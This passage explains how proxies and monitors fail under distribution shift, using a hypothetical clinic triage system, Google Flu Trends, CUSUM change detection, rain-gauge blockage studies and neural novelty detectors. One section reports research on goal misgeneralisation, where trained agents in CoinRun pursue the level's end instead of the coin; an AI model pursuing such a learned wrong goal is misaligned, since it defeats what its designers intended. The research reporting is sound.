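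The effect of a penalty also depends on what it measures. Developers of language models commonly penalise differences in the actions a model chooses. In the insulin simulation, slightly smaller doses were only small differences in action, but over time they pushed patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in the resulting states avoided this.

The theorem compares two policies in the same world. If the new illness arrives and the triage system behaves exactly as before, the divergence between the system and its base policy is zero. The theorem then guarantees only that the system does at least as well as the base policy, which would also send these patients home as influenza cases. The correlation *r* comes from visits before the illness existed, so it may now be wrong. If the illness creates a situation that never arose under the base policy, the theorem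 does not apply.

The managers could instead compare this week's visits with records from before the illness and use the divergence as a warning. In week 1, the rare symptom combination rises from 1 visit in 10,000 to 5 in 10,004. That gives a χ² of about 0.0016, and with *r* at 0.9 the formula would deduct less than 0.02 standard deviations.

### A break that the average hides

Checking the correlation directly has a similar problem. Suppose the managers give each visit a quality score based on how quickly and confidently the system reached a diagnosis, then follow up a random sample of patients to see how well they did. The score and the outcome correlate at 0.90 among ordinary patients, but the correlation is negative among patients with the new illness, because those who look most like influenza cases get the fastest and most confident diagnoses and later become the most ill.

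By week 6, the new illness accounts for about 1% of visits. If scores and outcomes have the same average and spread in both groups, the overall correlation is

0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × (−0.90) = 0.882

If the managers estimate a correlation of this size from an audit of 200 visits, the standard error is about 0.013. The drop of 0.018 is only about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. The audit would include two of the new patients on average, and there is a 13% chance that it would include none. The managers would need to audit roughly 1,000 visits to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

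Auditing twenty patients with the new illness would be enough to show that the correlation is negative among them, since a correlation of −0.90 in a sample of that size has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.96 to −0.76. But managers would need about 2,000 random audits to find twenty such patients, and they could sample them deliberately only if they already suspected that these patients form a group.

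Even a manager who knew the new overall correlation would have little reason to react. Lowering the correlation from 0.90 to 0.882 in Laidlaw and colleagues' formula raises the recommended penalty by only about 8%. The guarantee applies to the average over all visits, so it can hold while the system harms every patient in the new group.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

In the examples so far, the designers chose the proxy, but a trained system can also learn one on its own, even when its reward is correct. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

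*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the standard demonstration, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers placed it at random, agents often went past it to the end of the level, although they had never been rewarded for reaching the end itself. "Get the coin" and "go to the right end" had led to the same place in every training level, so the researchers could not tell from a perfect training score which of the two an agent had learned.

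A success rate in the new levels can also be misleading. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, mostly because the coin is often in the way. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin. The 2021 experiment leaves slightly more room for doubt, because its agents missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have.

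A modest amount of variety in training largely solved the problem in this game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that if the coin appeared anywhere in the last 20% of the training levels, the agent learned to find it anywhere. But the researchers already knew they had to vary the coin's position. Before an unknown illness appears, the clinics' designers do not know which features of their training data happen to coincide.

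### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-documented public system of this kind, and influenza surveillance closely resembles the clinic example. Google launched it in November 2008 to estimate influenza-like illness in the United States from people's searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already collected reports from doctors but published them after a delay of one to two weeks, while search data were available within about a day.

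Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how they built it:

1. They counted how often people in each region made each of the 50 million most common searches every week.
2. They tested each search separately to find out how well its frequency matched the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness in nine regions.
3. They ranked the searches by average correlation and kept the top 45, because that number gave the best fit on data held back for checking.
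4. They fitted a single formula to 1,152 data points, which came from 128 weeks in each of the nine regions.

The model then matched 42 further weeks in each region with an average correlation of 0.97. There were some warning signs. Searches about high-school basketball ranked in the top 100 because the basketball season coincides with influenza season, and "oscar nominations" ranked 81st. The CDC supplied no data for weeks outside the influenza season, so the team could not fit or check the model on them. Ginsberg and colleagues also warned that they could not be sure how people would search during a pandemic, and did not intend the system to replace ordinary surveillance.

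A new H1N1 influenza virus caused a pandemic within months, reaching the United States in spring 2009, outside the usual flu season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with doctors' reports by adding up each week's illness above the seasonal baseline. For the spring wave, Google's national total was 3% of the total from doctors' reports. In New York City, influenza-like illness peaked at 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for the state peaked at 1.4%.

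Yet over the same months, the national estimates and the doctors' reports had an R² of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. Correlation measures whether two series move together, regardless of the size of each one's movements, so an estimate that rises in the right weeks by a thirtieth of the right amount can correlate almost perfectly with the true figures.

Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, report a much lower correlation for the first wave, 0.29 (an R² of about 0.08). They left out two weeks of intense media coverage around the start of May, when doctor visits first rose sharply. A few weeks may therefore account for much of the high correlation that Olson and colleagues found. The size of the error is clear whichever correlation is used.

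It is less certain why the model missed the wave. Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, note that 42% of the model's search volume was for complications of flu, including the misspelling "pnumonia", and that people made fewer of these searches during the pandemic. People may also search differently in spring than in winter. And people with mild illness may have been quicker to see a doctor in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would have raised the doctors' figures without a matching rise in searches. *The Parable of Google Flu*, published in *Science* in 2014, emphasises the season, describing the original system as part flu detector and part winter detector. That fits the spring failure well, but the original model also underestimated the larger autumn wave, so the season is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

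Google's search data contained evidence of the pandemic. Searches for "symptoms of flu", one of the model's original 45 searches, kept tracking doctor visits throughout. But searches about influenza symptoms made up only 8% of the model's search volume, so they had little influence on the estimate. New searches such as "swine flu" had none, because the model included only searches that had correlated with doctor visits in earlier seasons.

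In September 2009, Google replaced the model with one trained partly on the first months of the pandemic. The new model used about 160 searches, most of which contained the word "flu", and followed the autumn wave fairly well nationally. In the 2012–13 season, however, it erred in the opposite direction and overestimated flu. Its total for excess illness was 268% of the doctors' figure nationally, 208% in the Mid-Atlantic states and 296% in New York City. Its national estimate peaked three weeks late, at 10.6% of visits compared with a true peak of 6.1%. The national R² for that season was still 0.90.

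Many commentators blamed the overestimates on alarming news coverage, which may have led healthy people to search for influenza. *The Parable of Google Flu* argues that news coverage cannot fully explain them, because the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and earlier influenza scares had not had this effect. It suggests that changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could have increased the searches that the model counted. The first was reported two months before the run of overestimates began, but the second came too late to have started it. The evidence remains circumstantial because Google never published its list of search terms.

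The form of Goodhart's law that applies also depends on which of these explanations is correct. If Google's changes to its search engine inflated the counts, the company made its own measure less accurate while trying to improve another product, which resembles the causal form. In spring 2009, by contrast, a new virus was enough to make the measure inaccurate, with no change to the model.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, partly defend the system. Earlier critics had compared its estimates with the CDC's final figures, which nobody has when the estimates are made. Officials use provisional figures instead. The system's mean squared error was 33 times that of the provisional figures in the 2012–13 season and about 2.5 times in the other seasons. Kandula and Shaman then corrected each estimate using the previous three weeks of search estimates and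 CDC data. This reduced the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and made the estimates more accurate than the provisional figures. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* also found that search data improved estimates when the researchers kept refitting the relation between searches and flu.

So the searches did contain useful information, and the 2012–13 failure was avoidable. Both corrections work only because the CDC independently counts the doctor visits that the searches are supposed to predict, and both need some weeks of past errors. Kandula and Shaman's data begin with the 2009–10 season, so their study does not show whether the method would have detected the first wave of the pandemic. Google ended the service in 2015.

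### Good rankings with the wrong numbers

Medical prediction models can fail in much the same way as Google Flu Trends, because their usual headline metric, the AUC, also ignores scale. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to one without it. If a model doubled everyone's predicted risk, its AUC would not change.

*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tested a model of severe tooth loss, built on a 2016 US health survey, on later surveys without updating it. The model's AUC barely changed, from 0.864 in 2016 to 0.850 in 2024. But the ratio of observed to predicted cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79, so by 2024 the model was predicting about 27% more cases than there were. A health department could still have used it to decide whom to examine first, but would have overestimated how many dentists it needed.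 The test used only survey data; in actual use, the model's predictions might also have changed who received treatment.

The error need not grow steadily. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* did a similar test with a score built on 2015 data. The AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 in every later survey up to 2023. But in 2017 the score predicted that 8.9% of adolescents would report a suicide attempt, and 7.4% did. The observed rate had fallen since 2015, while changes in the answers the score uses had raised its predictions. The ratio of observed to predicted cases was 0.83 in 2017, 0.92 in 2019, 1.02 in 2021 and 0.90 in 2023, so someone who checked only in 2021 would have found the predictions almost exactly right.

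## How soon a small change can be told from noise

Even someone who regularly compares a score with real outcomes has to decide how large a difference justifies an alarm. A lower threshold catches real changes sooner but causes more false alarms from chance variation. Statisticians have worked on this trade-off since the 1920s and 1930s, when manufacturers wanted to monitor product quality. Their field, sequential change detection, studies how soon an observer can detect a change in the process behind the data when the data arrive one piece at a time.

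### Adding up weak evidence

The oldest method compares each new observation with a fixed limit, often three standard deviations from the average. It ignores earlier observations, so a run of slightly high weeks never adds up to an alarm. The CUSUM procedure (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running total of the evidence. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, set out its steps:

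1. Choose a distribution *f*₀ for ordinary data and a distribution *f*₁ for data after the change.
2. For each new observation *x*, calculate the log-likelihood ratio *Z* = ln(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)), which is positive if the observation is more likely after the change than before it.
3. Add *Z* to the running total *W*. If the result is negative, reset *W* to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold.

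Without the reset, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total, and evidence of a real change would first have to cancel it. The reset also removes the need to guess when the change began, because *W* always equals the total for the start date that best fits the data.

If the change raises the average of normally distributed data by *d* standard deviations, *Z* is *dx* − *d*²/2, where *x* is the number of standard deviations by which the observation exceeds the ordinary average. Suppose the clinic managers want to detect a lasting rise of 20 in the weekly count of influenza-like visits. The count has an average of 400 and a standard deviation of 20, so *d* is 1.

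| Week | Visits | *x* | *Z* | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 430 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 405 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 440 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 425 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 3.0 |

No single week comes near the three-standard-deviation limit of 460, but the CUSUM total is already more than half its alarm threshold of about 4.8. With that threshold, chance alone would trigger the CUSUM roughly once in 740 weeks, as often as it would push a single week over 460.

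The CUSUM's advantage over the fixed limit is greatest for small changes that last. If an illness added a steady 10 visits a week, the fixed limit would take about 160 weeks on average to produce an alarm. A CUSUM designed for a rise of that size, with the same false-alarm rate, would take about 29. The CUSUM helps much less with an illness that doubles every week, because each week brings more new cases than all the previous weeks together.

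### The shortest possible delay

A detector's average run length is the average number of observations before it raises a false alarm. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, worked out how short the delay in detecting a change can be for a given run length. He used the worst-case delay, which is the average delay when the change comes at the least favourable time and after the least favourable data. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that begins when the running total is zero.

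When false alarms are very rare, the shortest possible delay is approximately:

delay ≈ ln γ / *D*(*f*₁‖*f*₀)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data from the new distribution can be told apart from data from the old one:

*D*(*f*₁‖*f*₀) = ∫ *f*₁(*x*) ln(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)) d*x*

*D* is the average value of *Z* after the change, measured in nats. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula by noting that each observation after the change adds *D* nats of evidence on average, and that the detector needs ln γ nats before it can raise an alarm without exceeding its limit on false alarms.

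After a shift of *d* standard deviations, *x* averages *d*, so *dx* − *d*²/2 averages *d*²/2. With one false alarm per 10,000 observations, ln γ is 9.21. A shift of one standard deviation then takes about 18 observations to detect (9.21/0.5), and a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,840 (9.21/0.005).

A smaller shift therefore delays detection much more than a stricter limit on false alarms does. A shift one-tenth the size takes 100 times as long to detect, whereas making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3 nats to the evidence needed, or about 5 observations for the larger shift and 460 for the smaller one.

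Lorden's formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become very rare, and at one per 10,000 observations it overestimates the delay. Standard approximations for CUSUM give a delay of about 15 observations for the larger shift and about 600 for the smaller. The formula gives longer delays because a threshold of ln γ, here 9.21, keeps false alarms within the permitted rate but can be far stricter than necessary. For the smaller shift, that threshold would produce a false alarm only about once in two million observations.

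Lorden showed that CUSUM achieves the shortest delay in the limit. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it does so exactly for any required run length. If the observations are independent and both distributions are known, no other analysis of the same data can improve on CUSUM in Lorden's worst case. An observer who needs to detect the change sooner has to accept more false alarms or find data in which the change is larger.

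The result depends on how one measures delay. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes Moshe Pollak's alternative measure, which averages over the data before the change instead of assuming the worst case. This measure gives the same limiting formula, but CUSUM is no longer always the best procedure. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure has shorter delays when the change comes late.

Real observations are often not independent, since weeks with many influenza cases usually follow one another. *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* (2015) extends the lower limits on detection delay to such data, provided that the average evidence per observation settles to a steady positive value. A growing outbreak violates this condition in a way that helps detection, because each week brings more evidence than the last.

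Some changes are distinct enough to detect almost immediately. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* applies the theory to the moment a language model starts to make things up. From 33 measurements of the model's output, it estimates a divergence of about 3.5 nats per token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, the change could be detected within one or two tokens if one false alarm every hundred tokens were acceptable. The divergence estimate assumes that the measurements are normally distributed and independent of one another. The delay is also approximate, because it comes from a limit for very rare false alarms, which is imprecise for delays this short.

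### When the clinics would notice

In the clinics, the number of new cases starts at 4 and doubles every week. Suppose that patients arrive independently and that the managers raise an alarm when a weekly figure is three standard deviations from its ordinary average. The table gives the first week in which the expected figure crosses that limit.

| Weekly figure | Average and standard deviation | Alarm limit | Week of alarm | New cases so far |
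|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza-like visits | 400 ± 20 | 460 | 5 | 124 |
| Share of correct diagnoses | 90% ± 0.3 points | 89.1% | 6 | 252 |
| All visits | 10,000 ± 100 | 10,300 | 8 | 1,020 |
| Deaths | 20 ± 4.5 | 33.4 | 12 | 16,380 |

These dates can vary by chance. The expected influenza-like count in week 5 is 464, so an alarm is only slightly more likely than not that week, but almost certain by week 6.

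The managers' own score triggers the alarm in week 6, when the 128 new patients reduce it to about 88.9%. This requires someone to supply each patient's correct diagnosis the same week. If laboratory results took three weeks, the alarm would come in week 9.

If the system supplies its own labels, the score never falls. Suppose the clinics record the provisional diagnosis as the final one for every patient with the new illness. Each of these patients then counts as a success. By week 9 the score is more than three standard deviations above normal, which the managers would probably take for an improvement.

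All of these figures mix the new patients with many others. The count for the rare symptom combination, normally one a week, rises to five in week 1. For Poisson counts, a rise in the average from λ₀ to λ₁ has a divergence of λ₁ ln(λ₁/λ₀) − λ₁ + λ₀. This is about 4 nats for the rare combination and 0.02 for the influenza-like count, so the same four patients provide about 200 times as much evidence in the rare-combination count.

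### Searching thousands of counts

Before the illness appears, the managers have no reason to choose this combination. They could instead track 10,000 rare combinations, each of which normally appears on average once a week. (One patient can show several combinations.) If five cases in a week set off an alarm, each combination will produce a false alarm by chance about once every 270 weeks. Across all 10,000, that makes about 37 false alarms a week, so the managers need a higher limit.

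| Cases needed for an alarm | False alarms per week | Chance of an alarm for the new illness in week 1 | Chance in week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 | 63% | 100% |
| 6 | 5.9 | 26% | 100% |
| 7 | 0.8 | 8% | 100% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 2% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.4% | 63% |

An alarm set at eight cases produces about one false alarm in ten weeks and detects the illness in week 2, when only 12 people have had it. This is three weeks earlier than the influenza-like count and four weeks earlier than the score.

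Detection delay grows slowly with the number of variables watched. For CUSUM, *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) reports that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Watching *M* variables instead of one makes false alarms about *M* times as frequent. Raising the threshold by about ln *M* restores the original rate and lengthens the delay by about (ln *M*)/*D*.

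With 10,000 variables, the extra 9.2 nats mean that detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes about 18 more observations, but detecting a shift a tenth as large takes about 1,840 more. A wide search therefore adds little delay only if the change is strong in at least one of the variables. The clinics meet this condition. Tracking a million combinations there instead of 10,000 would raise the alarm limit only from 8 cases to 10, for about the same number of false alarms, and the managers would then expect to catch the illness in week 3.

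However, this gain depends on the clinics recording the symptoms that reveal the illness and tracking them together. Otherwise, the managers have to rely on the count of influenza-like illnesses.

### Changes of unknown size and form

Designers of a CUSUM detector must specify in advance the change it should detect. If they expect a shift of one standard deviation, each observation *x* adds *x* − 0.5 to a running total. When the true shift is only 0.1 standard deviations, the average addition is −0.4, so the total tends to fall back towards zero even after the change. At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 observations, this detector takes about 2,800 observations to detect the shift, compared with 600 for one designed for a shift of 0.1.

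Lorden also studied a version for changes of unknown size. It tests every possible start date and every size above a chosen minimum, and raises an alarm if the evidence for the best-fitting combination is strong enough. In the limit of very rare false alarms, the delay is the same as if the designers had known the size.

At ordinary false-alarm rates, the extra flexibility has a price, because more possible explanations give chance more opportunities to fit one of them. Lorden's guarantee, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky present it, limits the probability that a test started at a given moment ever raises a false alarm to at most

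e^(−*h*) × (1 + *h*/*I*)

where *h* is the threshold and *I* is the divergence for the smallest shift of interest. Keeping this probability below one in 10,000 is enough to guarantee an average of at least 10,000 observations between false alarms. If the smallest shift is one standard deviation, *h* has to be about 12.5, compared with 9.2 for a known change. If it is a tenth of a standard deviation, *h* rises to about 17.4. Bartroff and Tartakovsky call this guarantee usually too pessimistic, so the real price is probably lower. Later versions by Lorden and Pollak estimate the size of the shift from earlier observations, which requires less computation.

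Not knowing how large a change will be is less serious than not knowing which quantity to watch. Suppose fever and a certain rash each appear in 100 of 10,000 weekly visits and are unrelated, so about one patient a week has both. If the number with both rises to nine while the two totals stay at 100, a detector that watches fever and rash separately gains no evidence of the change, however long it runs. Neural-network detectors learn their own measure of what is unusual, but that measure may also leave out the quantity that has changed.

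The distribution of the data before a change may also be uncertain. Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, notes that most research fixes the false alarm rate for one given pre-change distribution. Mei instead fixes the detection delay for one given post-change distribution and then makes false alarms as rare as possible.

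Small errors in the baseline matter a great deal when a search covers many rare events. If each of the 10,000 combinations appears 1.5 times a week instead of once, an alarm at eight cases produces about 1.7 false alarms a week rather than one every ten weeks. Seasonal changes cause a similar problem for the influenza-like count. If managers could not correct for the season and used a standard deviation of 100 instead of 20, the alarm limit would be 700 visits, and the new illness would not push the count above it until week 8.

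### Rain gauges that report zero

Some failures produce ordinary readings, so a check for impossible or extreme values cannot find them. A rain gauge blocked by dust or debris, for example, reports zero, which is also the most common correct value in most places. In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, Tematelewo (2024) and four colleagues measured how long it takes to detect blocked gauges by comparing them with neighbouring gauges.

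Lorden's accounting shows why this is slow. If the neighbours' readings imply an 80% chance of rain at a gauge, a working gauge would report zero 20% of the time and a blocked one always would. A zero then adds ln(1/0.2), or 1.6 nats, of evidence for a blockage, and six such days reach 9.2 nats. If the chance of rain is 1%, a zero adds only 0.01 nats and more than 900 such days are needed, so daily checks in dry weather provide almost no evidence.

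The study used real readings from 81 stations in Oklahoma and 23 stations in Kenya that belong to the Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory (TAHMO). The researchers simulated blockages by replacing a station's readings with zeros from a chosen day until the end of the year. They compared four methods:

- The FZ-filter counts the days on which a gauge reports zero although the median of its neighbours shows rain.
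- Kernel regression predicts a gauge's rainfall from other stations, giving nearer ones more weight.
- The joint Gaussian model predicts it from the historical relations among all stations in the network.
- The conditional mixture model uses up to five neighbours to predict both whether it rained and how much.

Sending a technician to a working gauge wastes money, so the researchers looked for settings at which no more than 20% of alarms were false and no more than 5% of blockages went undetected. The table gives the shortest average delay, in days, that they found when the blocked gauges were scattered at random.

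| Method | Oklahoma, 5% blocked | Oklahoma, 20% blocked | Kenya, 5% blocked | Kenya, 20% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FZ-filter | 50 | 55 | 130 | Not achieved |
| Kernel regression | 16 | 15 | 70 | 60 |
| Joint Gaussian model | 16 | 12 | 75 | 62 |
| Conditional mixture model | 10 | 12 | 20 | 30 |

Every method was slower in Kenya, where rain was less frequent and more local. But the best method was still much faster than TAHMO's existing check against satellite data, which takes about 90 days.

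The exact delays are uncertain. With 15% of Oklahoma's gauges blocked, the joint Gaussian model's delay is 10 days in one of the study's analyses and 66 days in another with the same limits on errors. The conditional mixture model's lead in Kenya is more certain because it appears in both analyses. The simulated blockages were sudden, complete and permanent, so the study does not show how long a partly blocked gauge would go unnoticed.

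Waiting longer made alarms more reliable. With 5% of gauges blocked and 5% of blockages missed, half of kernel regression's alarms in Oklahoma were false at an average delay of 15 days, compared with 3% at 30 days. In Kenya, 15% of the conditional mixture model's alarms were false at 30 days and 7% at 90 days.

The conditional mixture model was the most accurate method but also the hardest to use. It needs about a year of past data for a station and its neighbours, which roughly half of TAHMO's stations lack. It also cannot assess a gauge on a day when any of the chosen neighbours fails to report, which rules out more than half of its station models on a typical day. Kernel regression and the joint Gaussian model can work with whichever neighbours report, so Tematelewo suggests they may be better for much of the network.

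Distance also weakens the signal. In the analysis with 15% of gauges blocked, the conditional mixture model's delay in Oklahoma rose from 27 to 78 days when the researchers ignored all neighbours within 50 kilometres. The joint Gaussian model could no longer meet the limits on errors once the researchers excluded neighbours within 15 kilometres.

A dust storm can block several neighbouring gauges at once, and their zero readings then seem correct when compared with each other. In Kenya, the conditional mixture model detected pairs of blocked gauges inside the network after an average of 45 days, but could not meet the limits on errors for groups of four or more. Kernel regression and the joint Gaussian model, which also use data from distant stations, detected groups of five after 87 and 104 days respectively. At the edge of the network, where gauges have fewer working neighbours, no method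 could handle groups of three or more. Comparing one clinic with the others would have the same weakness if the new illness reached them all in the same week.

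## Why learned novelty detectors miss some kinds of novelty

A learned novelty detector uses features that a neural network has learned to score how much each input differs from the training data, so no one has to choose in advance which count managers should watch. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection when the detector works on single inputs to a trained model, and open-set recognition when the aim is to find categories missing from the training data.

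In the clinics, such a detector would read each chart and flag patients whose illness resembles none of the 50 known ones. Whether it flags the new illness depends on what it measures.

### How detectors score one input

A neural-network classifier first turns an input into a list of numbers, *z*, called features, each of which responds to some pattern. For each known category, it multiplies the features by a set of learned weights and adds up the results to get the category's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Three of the four main detectors use numbers from this process, and the fourth needs a separate model.

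| Detector | Score | When an input looks new |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | The highest probability of any known category | No category is clearly more likely than the others |
| Maximum logit | The highest logit | No category gets strong support |
| Mahalanobis distance | The smallest value of (*z* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*z* − μ) over the categories | The features are far from every category's average |
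| Likelihood | *p*(*x*) under a generative model, which learns how the inputs themselves are distributed | The model assigns the input a low probability |

In the Mahalanobis formula, μ is a category's average features and Σ describes how features ordinarily vary together. A departure from the average counts for less in directions where known patients already differ a lot.

The first two scores can disagree. Suppose one patient's logits for influenza, a cold and pneumonia are 10, 5 and 5, and another's are 5, 0 and 0. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both patients have a 98.7% probability of influenza, but the first patient's maximum logit is twice as high. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compared detectors on nine common datasets and found that scores sensitive to the size of the logits tended to work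 best.

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, which is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen new input as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUROC does not depend on how rare the new inputs are. Suppose the scores of ordinary patients and of patients with the new illness are normally distributed with the same spread. The table shows how many of the four new patients in week 1 the detector would flag on average.

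| AUROC | If it also flags 500 ordinary patients | If it also flags 20 ordinary patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.97 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Using a detector with an AUROC of 0.90, doctors who had time to review only about 20 charts a week would miss all four about half the time.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that detectors based on logits respond mainly to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. They trained a network on six of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested it on all ten. On average, images from the known categories activated about 10 features above a threshold of 1, while images from the new categories activated about 6.

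The backgrounds, rather than the objects, could have caused the missing activity. To check, Dietterich and Guyer trained another network on eight kinds of object, then blurred only the object in each test photograph. Any feature whose activation changed had to depend at least partly on the object. They used this information to analyse 857 photographs of seven kinds of object the network had not learned. Features that normally respond to a known object and raise its logit accounted for almost all the variation in how new the photographs looked. In the photograph that looked newest, weaker responses from these features produced 83% of the logit drop that the researchers could trace to object-related features.

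The hypothesis also implies that maximum logit should work better than Mahalanobis distance, because maximum logit uses only the features that matter to a category. It did work better in all five of their comparisons, with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.597 on CIFAR-10. On a small subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the figures were 0.814 and 0.454, so the Mahalanobis detector did worse than guessing. This is only indirect support, since any detector that ignores irrelevant features might have the same advantage.

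A more specific prediction is that obscuring a familiar object will make it look new. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC for telling them from new ones fell from 0.671 to 0.540. Similarly, a clinic's detector might flag an ordinary influenza case as new if half the patient's form is blank.

The hypothesis implies that these detectors will miss something new if all the familiar features are also present. Dietterich and Guyer expect a photograph that contains both a known and an unknown object to pass as familiar, because the known object activates all the usual features. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately, but a doctor cannot separate a patient's symptoms as easily. If patients with the new illness have all the usual signs of influenza as well as the rare combination, their influenza logit may be as high as that of patients who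 have influenza.

### Features that the classifier suppresses

Even when a feature responds strongly to the rare combination, the classifier may suppress that response. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes the attenuation hypothesis to explain this. Under this hypothesis, training separates the known categories by giving each one small weights on features that mainly help to identify other categories. Those small weights also suppress responses that could show that an input belongs to no known category.

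For example, suppose the influenza weights for three features are 1, 1 and 0.01. A typical influenza patient has feature values of 3, 3 and 0, which give a logit of 6. A patient with the new illness has values of 3, 3 and 5. The third value is very unusual for influenza, but it adds only 0.05 to the logit, so the new patient looks slightly more like an influenza case than the typical influenza patient does.

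COSTARR, the detector that Rabinowitz and colleagues built, brings the suppressed features back:

1. It picks the category with the highest logit.
2. It joins the raw features and the weighted features into one list.
3. It measures how closely the direction of this list matches the average for correctly classified training examples of that category, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. It multiplies the result by the highest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

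In the influenza example, if the typical patient's features match the category average, step 3 gives 1 for that patient and 0.88 for the new patient.

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested COSTARR on five networks trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories. The table gives the AUROC on NINCO, a collection of images designed to contain none of those categories. They describe PostMax as the previous best detector.

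| Network | Maximum logit | Maximum softmax | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.729 | 0.768 | 0.722 | 0.816 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.765 | 0.799 | 0.817 | 0.863 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.820 | 0.831 | 0.864 | 0.875 |
| ViT-H | 0.786 | 0.828 | 0.857 | 0.896 |
| Hiera-H | 0.786 | 0.835 | 0.872 | 0.907 |

The gain over PostMax is largest on ResNet-50, the oldest network, but maximum softmax did better than PostMax there, and the gain over maximum softmax is only about half as large. Maximum softmax also beat maximum logit on all five networks, although Wang and colleagues, and Dietterich and Guyer, found the reverse on other data. The best simple score evidently depends on the network and the images.

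The gains are better established than the explanation for them. Rabinowitz and colleagues tried a version using only the weighted features, where the suppressed responses stay suppressed. On a measure that also requires the system to label known images correctly, this version scored 0.807 with Hiera-H on NINCO, against 0.812 for the full method and 0.784 for PostMax. Most of the improvement on that network therefore seems to come from comparing inputs with a category average. On ResNet-50, the weighted features alone scored 0.365 and the full method 0.699, so the raw features were needed there.

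Findings also conflict on how features respond to new inputs. Dietterich and Guyer and Wang and colleagues found weaker responses, but PostMax relies on responses being stronger overall. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that neither pattern holds consistently, so the familiarity hypothesis may describe some networks much better than others.

### Answers to a different question

Li and colleagues argue more broadly that detectors based on probabilities or features do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Those based on probabilities measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign, and those based on features measure whether the input's features are far from those of the training data.

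A network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as novel with an AUROC of only 0.537. The training task had not required the network to represent the difference between cats and dogs, much as a value-equivalent model need not represent differences that its value functions ignore.

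To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both known and new images. Even with this advantage, which real detectors never have, the oracle could not fully separate the two groups in fresh examples. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. That is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate the same features better, but an ordinary detector is unlikely to do so without examples of the new images.

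Detectors also have trouble using the information that the features contain. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best revealed a particular set of new images, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one set made detection worse on others, so a designer would have to know what kind of novelty to expect before choosing them.

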